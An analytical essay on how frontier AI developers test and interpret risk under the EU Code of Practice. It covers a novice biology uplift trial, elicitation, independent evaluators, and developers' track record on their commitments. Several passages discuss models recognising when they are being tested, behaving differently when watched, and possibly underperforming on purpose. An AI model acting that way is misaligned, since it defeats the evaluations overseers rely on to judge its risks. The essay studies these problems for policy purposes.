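The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but that difference was not quite significant either (P = 0.059). It was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

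Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between benchmarks and practice. Experts write benchmark questions in expert language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, for instance, models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

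The other explanation is that the participants used the models badly. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to look at. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone might not have changed much.

### What the trial cannot show

The trial leaves open whether the models helped novices. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the main result is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

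After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers pooled the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the pooled analysis wasn't planned in advance and its interval is also consistent with no benefit.

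The same data could lead to a pass or a fail, depending on the acceptance criterion. The models pass if the engineer's company requires "no statistically significant help to novices", but fail if it requires evidence that they don't double a novice's chance of success. Under the Code, the developer chooses the criterion.

The trial also can't show how much help later models would give. Most of its models were on the market in June 2025, GPT-5 arrived only in the seventh week, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. People are getting better at using AI, and newer biology tools make fewer of the errors that held participants back. The trial also didn't cover trained biologists, the difficulty of obtaining materials, or a complete project.

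Repeating the study for every new model would be slow. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, two more than the engineer has for all the testing, and the results appeared six months after the last session.

### The same test can be unfair to different models

The participants' trouble getting good answers is an everyday version of the elicitation problem. Developers can draw out more of a model's ability than a novice can, but they don't know when they have reached the maximum. A model may fail a test only because nobody has found the right prompt yet.

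Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how much prompts affect estimates of how well models can tell a test from real use. They showed each model transcripts of conversations and asked whether each one came from a test or from real use. An earlier team had chosen five questions that worked well with GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues instead searched for the best combination of up to five questions for each model.

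A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation of tests from real use. Using the fixed questions lowered a model's score by up to 0.08. Some prompts that worked very well for one model did little better than chance with another.

This supports Schuett and colleagues' warning that a single prescribed technique could underestimate some models. But if each developer finds its own best prompts, part of the difference between two scores may come from how hard each developer searched. A standard could instead hold the effort constant, for example by requiring the same number of attempts from the same pool of prompts. Li and colleagues did roughly this with a pool of 20 questions. This is harder for a hacking test, where the developer may also need to build tools for the model.

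### Models that recognise a test

The models in that experiment were fairly good at recognising tests. The full collection contained 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

The score depends partly on which transcripts the researchers use. Every model was more inclined to judge a conversation real if a Claude model had written the replies, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the answers. A badly chosen set of transcripts could therefore change the ranking of the models.

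A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act differently because of it. Evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers changed a model's rate of covert misbehaviour by inserting or removing thoughts about being tested in its written reasoning. Models that mention being tested also often behave more safely. But the paper also cites work on openly available reasoning models in which such edits had little or no effect on the answers.

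*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was aligned, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A model that makes no such remarks may also be hard to assess, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that recognises a test of ability still has to know the answers, so recognition needn't spoil the test unless the model deliberately does badly. Recognition is more damaging in a test of whether a model behaves well, because the model may behave differently when it doesn't think it is being tested. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks the situation isn't real.

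Evaluations of loss of control depend heavily on tests of behaviour. More realistic tests would help, but a developer can't put a model in a real power station to see what it does, and next year's model may recognise a simulation that this year's model did not.

### Why methods from nuclear power and aviation transfer poorly

Even if the engineer solved all these problems and knew exactly what the model can do, the company would still need to know how likely the model is to cause harm. Older industries estimate the likelihood of harm using probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale example, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975, and the aerospace industry uses similar methods.

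The analyst breaks an accident down into smaller events, such as a pump failing and its backup failing too, then assigns each event a probability and diagrams how the events combine. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to its causes, while an event tree starts from a first failure and follows what might happen next. Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown without waiting for one because they know a reactor's parts well and can study how often each one fails.

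*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method works less well for frontier AI. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The method assumes that analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail. That is easier for a reactor, which has one main job and a known set of parts, than for a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything and whose errors can look like correct answers.

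People who misuse AI also adapt. Unlike a failing pump, an attacker looks for weaknesses in the backup system, and defenders respond in turn. An estimate based on last year's attacks and defences may soon be out of date.

The calculation itself can go wrong because the events aren't independent. Imagine a cyberattack with four steps, and suppose that an attacker with a model's help has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is:

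0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

But a model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others too. In the extreme case, attackers who complete the first step always complete the rest, and the chance of a successful attack is 50%, eight times as high as if the steps were independent. The real figure lies between the two. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified. Estimating the connections is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly. A risk model with five quantities has 10 pairs to consider, and one with ten has 45.

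Reactors also have such dependencies, since one earthquake can disable both the pump and its backup. AI differs from them partly in degree, and some researchers are adapting the older methods to AI, for example by estimating risk in broad bands. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most existing standards for managing AI risks date from before frontier AI and address systems with a narrow purpose. A developer that follows them will have a sensible process but not much help with a system that has thousands of uses.

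### What the workshop left open

Some proposals for AI build risk estimates from attack scenarios, and others use networks of linked probabilities. The workshop didn't settle which to use. Its participants expected the field to need several models for different purposes, as in climate science. Much more basic questions also remained open:

- **How many scenarios are enough?** Nobody has an objective way to decide. A risk model that includes only some of the possible attacks will tend to underestimate the total risk.
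- **How detailed should a model be?** More detail captures more of reality, but it requires data that often don't exist and can make a guess look precise.
- **How does a test score become a probability?** Somebody has to judge how far a 10-point rise on a hacking benchmark improves an attacker's chances. Experts who know both the subject and AI are scarce.
- **Can language models stand in for the experts?** Their estimates sometimes resemble those of people, but this would mean using AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems.
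- **How can anyone check the result?** Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods. There are no records of the AI catastrophes that these models are meant to prevent.
- **When should a model change?** Participants generally preferred to update it after important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates.

To show under the Code that its risk is acceptable, a developer needs an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may in effect produce a lower bound. A lower bound above the company's limit would show that the risk is too high, but one below the limit would not show that the risk is acceptable.

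Some of the other questions are easier to work on. Researchers can vary the uncertain numbers in a model to see which ones change the result, and concentrate on measuring those. They can also test one part of the model at a time. A trial like the one with novices can show whether an assumption about how much AI helps at one stage is plausible, though it can't confirm an estimate of pandemic risk.

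More scientific research wouldn't solve every problem. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish three kinds: those that lack a scientific consensus, those in which AI safety practice conflicts with established risk management, and those in which people agree on what to do but don't do it. For instance, a company that already knows how to report the uncertainty in a test score can do so without waiting for a better theory of risk.

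### Imperfect tests have still informed decisions

Developers can't wait for the research to finish, and they can reasonably argue that an imperfect test can still be useful. Jackson and colleagues note that developers already use studies of human uplift to estimate how much releasing a model would change the threats people face, and argue that risk assessment should help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty rather than predict the future perfectly.

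OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra supports this view. None of its biology tests measured the probability of an attack, but without them the company would have had to rely on its staff's general impressions to decide whether the model needed stronger safeguards.

Flawed tests can still be useful for comparing models. A quiz that exaggerates every model's skill by about the same amount will still show which model is more skilled. The comparison is less reliable if newer models are better at recognising the test or were trained on its questions, because the error then differs between models.

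Benchmark results provide a much stronger argument for adding safeguards than for leaving them out. The workshop's participants widely agreed that benchmarks are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and a high score may be enough to justify caution even if the real danger is small. A low score is reassuring only if the test was demanding, the developer tried hard to bring out the model's ability and the model wasn't holding back. Quick tests can no longer rule out much for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI already treats as having reached its lower tier. The developer of such a model has to rely more on laboratory studies, risk models and evidence that the safeguards work, and the methods for producing these are less settled than the methods for writing question-and-answer tests.

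## What expertise and labour does the interpretive work take?

Laboratory studies, risk models and tests of safeguards need people who can design them and interpret the results. The engineer with six weeks for testing can't do all this alone. A single assessment of biological risk requires at least five kinds of knowledge, and the EU Code is much clearer about some of them than others.

| Kind of knowledge | What the engineer needs it for | How the Code treats it |
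|---|---|---|
| The risk itself, here virology | Choosing a realistic task and judging half-right answers | Required of evaluation teams, with sample qualifications |
| Machine learning | Bringing out the model's full ability | Required of evaluation teams as "technical expertise" |
| Measurement and statistics | Deciding how many questions to ask and what a score means | Implied by the standards for a valid test, but not listed as a qualification |
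| Security | Protecting a version of the model that doesn't refuse | Required of outside evaluators, and of the developer in separate rules on security |
| Law | Deciding what "appropriate" demands | Not mentioned among the qualifications |

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the official text of the safety chapter, requires teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. It gives three signs that somebody has one or the other:

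- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or in wide use;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Suppose the company pairs a virologist with a doctorate and an engineer who has spent three years testing language models. This team fits the appendix well, but neither member may know much about the statistics involved. For example, the Code's glossary says that valid tests should have large enough samples, and suggests reporting how often human markers agree. If two virologists disagree on a third of the model's answers, the score depends heavily on who marked them. Publishing a method doesn't guarantee skill in measurement either, since Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in almost all the published benchmarks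 they reviewed.

The team may also need a lawyer. According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, signatories should interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Lawyers are trained to read this way, unlike most virologists.

Appendix 3.4 also lists what a team needs, including access to the model, computing power and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of the time for an evaluation. At that rate, one team would need 80 working days to evaluate the four compulsory risks, but six weeks contain only 30. The company needs several teams working at the same time, or it has to start long before the six weeks begin.

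### Finding a qualified outsider

In most cases the developer must also bring in independent evaluators. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, supported this requirement, and its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* argues that independent assessment helps ensure broad enough expertise and builds trust in the results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) adds that outsiders bring a wider range of methods.

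Under Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and suitable security. If they see confidential information, they must agree to protect it. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of an early search. If testing then takes another 20 working days, the process lasts eight weeks. A company that finds no evaluators must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

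Independence is harder to define than expertise. The glossary requires that an evaluator have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. But somebody has to pay for the tests, and the glossary doesn't specify how much of an evaluator's income may come from one customer. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from a developer may find it harder to report bad results than one that earns 5% and can afford to lose the contract.

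The AI Office has begun to fill in these details. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence the AI Office should expect from the evaluators that developers hire. The AI Office held the workshop online on 15 July, less than three weeks before the Commission could start enforcing the duties. It selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 took part, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

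The Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants reacted positively but also raised concerns and asked for clarification, including on the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its answers on 21 October and described them as its current views, which may change as the field develops. In late November, the European Commission was still asking, in another call, which further qualifications would suit evaluators who work inside a company for long periods.

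With a public scoring system, each developer would not have to define "adequately qualified" for itself. It would also be harder for developers to choose evaluators because they are undemanding. But the workshop covered only external evaluators, so developers choosing their own teams still have little guidance beyond the short list in Appendix 3.4.

### Deciding who is responsible

Commitment 8 of the Code covers who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 divides that responsibility into four parts and describes one way to allocate them.

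| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it in a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the company's whole risk process | A risk or audit committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer who doesn't also run research or product development |
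| Assurance | Advising the board on whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit |

Under the Code, a company that follows this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. The measure is one of the more specific parts of the Code because it gives developers an arrangement they can copy, unlike a phrase such as "appropriate risk tiers".

The EU found that its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) needed explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how developers should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the measure, followed by general principles of EU law and practice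 in other safety-critical industries. It uses this analysis to produce a list of priorities and a detailed checklist.

Lawyers write commentaries on clear laws too, so the study doesn't prove that the drafting was poor. A shared checklist may save companies a lot of duplicated work, but the checklist appeared more than 15 months after the Code, and until then signatories had to rely on their own reading. The effort needed to explain who does what suggests that explaining a vaguer requirement, such as a suitable safety margin, would take a lot of work.

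A company can make someone responsible for a risk they have no expertise in, such as a head of product who is responsible for biological risk but knows no biology. Measure 8.2 is meant to address this by requiring companies to provide the people responsible with staff, money, computing power and access to knowledge, in amounts "appropriate" to the risk.

### A start-up turns the AI Act into tasks

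There is little direct evidence about how teams translate legal text into engineering work, partly because companies rarely let outsiders watch. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, had access because Jarvers was the AI governance officer of the start-up they studied. The company makes software for training and supporting industrial workers, and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products weren't high-risk under the AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case later ones were.

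The work went through four steps:

1. Jarvers selected the relevant articles of the Act, mostly those on high-risk systems, and condensed them into 14 requirements, drawing on earlier advice from legal scholars.
2. In two meetings, he and the chief technology officer adapted the requirements to the company.
3. In November 2025, eight employees met for 90 minutes. In small groups they compared each requirement with what they already did and proposed actions, then together they placed the proposals on a chart of impact against effort.
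4. The researchers refined the results and agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer. The actions then became tickets in the system the developers already used.

The workshop took only 12 person-hours, the most management thought it could spare. Much of the interpretive work came earlier, when somebody had to decide which legal provisions mattered and what they meant.

The developers welcomed some requirements that matched their own plans. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the team already wanted a tool for tracing errors that customers reported, so one piece of software served both purposes. The developers already met other requirements, such as telling users they are dealing with an AI system, and mostly had to document this.

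The developers thought technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management had little to do with making a better product. All three fell in the chart's high-effort, low-impact corner, labelled "Money Pit". The developers already looked for risks when they debugged and reviewed code, and thought the formal process mainly served auditors. This is worrying for the EU Code, because a systemic risk assessment is also a formal process that produces evidence for somebody else. Developers who see it as paperwork may do it badly even if they have the right skills.

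The workshop changed some attitudes. One participant wrote that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". But seven of the eight participants agreed afterwards that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources, and one said the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that legal interpretation remains specialised work even when developers help plan the response.

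The study covered one small and unusually willing company, which already held certificates for managing security and AI. Employees may also have been polite to a colleague whose job was governance, although an outside co-facilitator and an independent academic supervisor reduced that problem. Follow-up lasted only eight weeks. The study is therefore better evidence of what the translation involves than of whether workshops have a lasting effect.

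### How developers at a large company rank risks

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, a much larger company. All of them had worked on reducing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. In interviews of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product and explained the order. They then took one risk that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, consequences and the controls against each.

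The developers mostly ranked risks by what they would do to the product. Fourteen considered how well the agent would do its task, 13 whether people would use it and 12 how badly it might fail in use. Eleven mentioned compliance with regulation. Broader harms such as job losses got less attention. The developers also described what made it hard to reduce risks:

| Difficulty | Developers who described it, out of 35 |
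|---|---|
| Safeguards add engineering work | 22 |
| The risk seems to belong to another team or to the organisation | 15 |
| Safeguards make the agent less useful | 12 |
| Other business priorities compete | 10 |
| Ways to assess the risk are lacking | 10 |
| Time is short | 9 |

These figures count only people who raised a subject in conversation, so the other 24 developers may still have considered regulation. The interviewees all came from one company and were probably more aware of risk than most, since they had all worked on the problem. They were not testing frontier models for catastrophic risks. Still, unclear ownership was a common complaint even though the company had an AI ethics board and its own governance software.

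One interviewee called themselves "the tech guy" and said that whatever they couldn't make reproducible was the organisation's responsibility. This is a fairly accurate description of most engineers' authority, though it may sound evasive. Another, who worked on an agent for legal and compliance tasks, said there was almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Goodwill would not have made up for the missing expertise in measurement.

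Some developers ranked a risk higher because nobody yet fully understood how to reduce it. The developers seem to have been more likely to overlook harms outside the product than harms that were technically hard to address.

Interview studies found similar problems before the AI Act applied. Ali, Christin and colleagues reported in 2023 that people responsible for AI ethics in companies often lacked formal authority, had to persuade colleagues and took personal risks in doing so. In the same year, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues described the "bridging work" of translating between specialists, which interviewees said teams didn't understand and which could lead to burnout. But a 2024 study by Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese suggests that practitioners aren't generally hostile to regulation, and that many already follow some of the required practices without thinking of them as compliance.

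### What the work costs, and for whom

The field studies don't give a monetary cost for the interpretive work. Lee and colleagues counted the developers who said that safeguards raised engineering costs but didn't give amounts, and the start-up study reports hours only for the workshop. The Code lists the resources that evaluation teams need but not what they cost. Any cost estimate for a full systemic risk assessment based on these sources would therefore depend on assumptions about staffing.

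A simple example shows why size matters. Suppose that each of the four compulsory risks takes a team of five people 20 working days, where the team size is invented:

4 risks × 20 days × 5 people = 400 person-days

This is less than half a day per person for a developer with 1,000 technical staff, but eight weeks per person for one with ten. The example leaves out computing costs, outside evaluators and laboratory studies, which would all raise the total. But a company that has built a good test can reuse part of it for the next model.

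The Code makes several concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises and to slightly larger "small mid-caps":

- They may give less detail in their reports to the AI Office, as far as their size and capacity require.
- One board member can oversee systemic risk instead of a committee, and periodic reviews by the board can take the place of an internal audit function.
- They may ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations and with giving independent researchers access to a model, and the Office "may" provide it.

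Under the Code, small firms may also be exempt from some reporting commitments. These concessions mostly reduce paperwork and management structure, while evaluations must still be at least state of the art. That is sensible for safety, but it gives small firms the least relief where they are likely to be weakest. The AI Office's offer of help could make up for this, though the Office doesn't have to accept a request.

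Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, objected to taking a developer's size into account. "What matters is the scale of the harms, not the provider," the AI researcher wrote, adding that nobody should take on a project without the resources to handle the liabilities. Bryson also doubted a possible defence of concessions for small firms, that few of them can train such large models, and expected AI to become more decentralised and use less energy. If that happens, concessions written for a few developers could apply to many.

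Shared materials would help small firms without lowering the standard. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, asked the Code's drafters for documentation and risk-assessment templates. METR's sample framework, which anyone may use freely, includes sections on qualified evaluation teams and their resources. The AI Act provides for a simplified technical documentation form for small firms, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found that it was still missing 18 months after the Act became law. The start-up didn't know whether to write full documentation or wait for the simplified form.

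Researchers have also produced many partial aids. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) describes papers that each turn part of the Act into something engineers can use, such as a product quality model or extra completion checks for machine-learning projects at a car software company. Somebody still has to choose among these aids and combine them. A large company can give that job to a department, but in a small one it may fall to whoever has time.

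### Are developers the right people for the job?

The usual argument for leaving these decisions to developers is that they know their models best. Schuett and colleagues made this argument about elicitation, where it is convincing. The start-up offers some support too, because its developers noticed that a debugging tool would also meet a legal requirement, a connection an outside lawyer could easily have missed.

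But knowing how to get the best performance from a model is only one of the skills in the table at the start of this section. It doesn't qualify anyone to interpret the Act or assess a pathogen. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues also point to the conflict of interest when a company evaluates its own model. The IBM interviews suggest that this conflict needn't involve bad faith, because people whose job is to make a product succeed tend to notice the risks that would make it fail.

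Companies can hire virologists, statisticians and lawyers, so a lack of training is partly a matter of money. Taking the work away from developers wouldn't make qualified people less scarce. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called the market for top talent willing to work in government "extremely tight". They also warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model because it had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by using headhunters, paying well above normal government rates and hiring quickly. A regulator that does the same gains expertise, but it draws on the same small pool of people as the companies it supervises.

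The problem of authority is harder to solve than the problem of training. Neither an engineer nor a statistician has any special standing to decide how much danger the public should accept. The company makes that decision, and under the Code's recommended arrangement, the executives who own the risk also run research or product development. A risk officer and the board can challenge them, but nobody in the arrangement represents the people an attack would harm.

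## What happens when developers interpret their own commitments?

AI companies have been interpreting their own promises for several years, and researchers have tried to check the results. Before researchers can say whether a company kept a general promise, they have to decide what keeping it would involve, just as engineers do before they can carry it out.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, protecting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and empowering their trust and safety teams.

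Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and wrote criteria for meeting each. A company got a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the criteria. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

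The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Scores on individual indicators varied even more.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team all the kinds of risk listed in the commitment | 2 |
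| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies have a commercial reason to describe what their models can do, so the top row is weak evidence of the promise's effect. More generally, the researchers had no measure of what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments.

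Some scores are also hard to interpret. Watermarking and related ways of labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, and many of those got full marks automatically. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, which the abstract gives as 17% and the results section as 22.9%. Only the 17% figure fits the individual scores in the paper. Eleven companies scored zero, but a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it.

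The scorers also had trouble with the vague wording. They initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, but two people who answered yes about as often as the final scores did would agree half the time by chance. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.5, which is only moderate agreement. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, along with differences in how much companies published.

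For example, Meta got the point for "protecting children" because it worked with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers had decided to give credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against the same goal. A stricter team could have justified a much lower average score from the same documents.

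### Comparing companies with the EU Code

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, avoided this problem by not giving scores. They searched more than a dozen companies' public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

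This weakens any claim that the drafters invented most of their demands. But a company can write about risk modelling without doing any, and Stelling and colleagues did not try to judge compliance.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades AI companies. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts reviewed eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. The grades combine what companies do with what they disclose, so a secretive company with good practices can get a low grade.

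The Institute's material also compares the companies on elicitation, which is more useful for the engineer. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation methods, and the table shows what the companies reported.

| Company and model | Reported elicitation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Named techniques for each area of testing, including prompts revised after failures and a version that doesn't refuse, both for weapons tests |
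| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests, and fixed time budgets for tests of machine-learning research |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts at some hacking tests; versions that don't refuse "where relevant", without saying in which tests |
| Meta, Llama 4; xAI, Grok-4; DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

These differences can easily change a result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving the task at least once is then:

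- 10% with one attempt;
- 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72% with 12 attempts;
- 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99% with 50 attempts.

Three companies could test this model, all follow a defensible procedure, and report that it fails, usually succeeds or almost always succeeds.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence against the companies than it appears. DeepSeek released R1, and Meta released Llama 4, before the final Code existed, and a company may use techniques that it doesn't mention. All the models date from 2025, and reporting has improved in at least one case. OpenAI's document on GPT-6 Astra specifies that tests for the company's higher biological tier used a version of the model that doesn't refuse. But when a company reports a low score without describing any elicitation, a regulator still can't tell whether the model or the test was weak.

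### A hiring law whose scope employers decided

Unlike the White House commitments, New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, carries penalties. It covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

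The law is unusually specific about measurement. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can still use the tool under this law.

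The larger gap is in the law's scope. The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the tool's output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a human conclusion. If a recruiter sorts 1,000 applications by a software score and reads the top 50, the employer can say that the score was one consideration among several and conclude that the law doesn't apply. The employer doesn't have to publish or explain that conclusion.

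In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. Eighteen employers, fewer than 5%, had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some presumably used no such software, some may have used it but decided the law didn't cover it, and some may have ignored the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which is what Wright and colleagues mean by "null compliance".

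Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but Wright and colleagues point out that employers' discretion could also explain the pattern. An employer who sees a bad result has a reason to reconsider whether the law covers the tool, so the published audits could look reassuring even if many tools were biased.

An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the city had done little to tell these possibilities apart. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, which misdirected three quarters of them.

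Local Law 144 therefore shows that a precise metric is not enough. The formula is clear, but the employer decides whether to use it, and the department relied largely on complaints from applicants who were unlikely to know that software had scored them.

### Who tested Claude Mythos 5.1?

Frontier developers have similar discretion over who tests their models. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it limited access to vetted users because this version has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity than Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model.

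About a week later, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the UK's AI Security Institute before release. The company had reportedly given similar American organisations access. It had never before left the Institute out of its pre-release tests. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. Both articles rely on the *Financial Times*, so they don't independently confirm its account.

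In apparent contrast, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company on 12 September to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR this access by 15 October, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

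The evidence doesn't establish that the September promise was a response to bad publicity. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports an alternative explanation from *Politico*. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. That request concerned models launched on 22 September, but a senior US official called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If the official was right, the policy may also have covered Mythos 5.1, in which case the decision wasn't entirely Anthropic's.

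Martino Lena writes that good faith, commercial judgement, outside pressure or some mix of these could explain either decision, and argues that safety shouldn't depend on which it was. This holds even if the White House was responsible, because the UK had no legal right to test the model first. The Institute's access depended on a company's willingness and, apparently, on another government's permission.

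An outside evaluator, METR (2026), did assess the model's ability to do AI research before release, mostly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that METR's findings were consistent with the company's own judgement that the risk was low. METR's assessment was useful, but it was not a substitute for the British tests, because it covered a different risk from hacking or biological weapons.

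### What evaluators may see and publish

"Independent evaluation" can describe quite different arrangements. METR carried out three pieces of work on Anthropic's models within about two months, under different terms.

| Work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Answers and scores from Anthropic, an interview, limited tests of the model | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
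| Review of the company's case on misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Redact any part or veto publication |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, 5 November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

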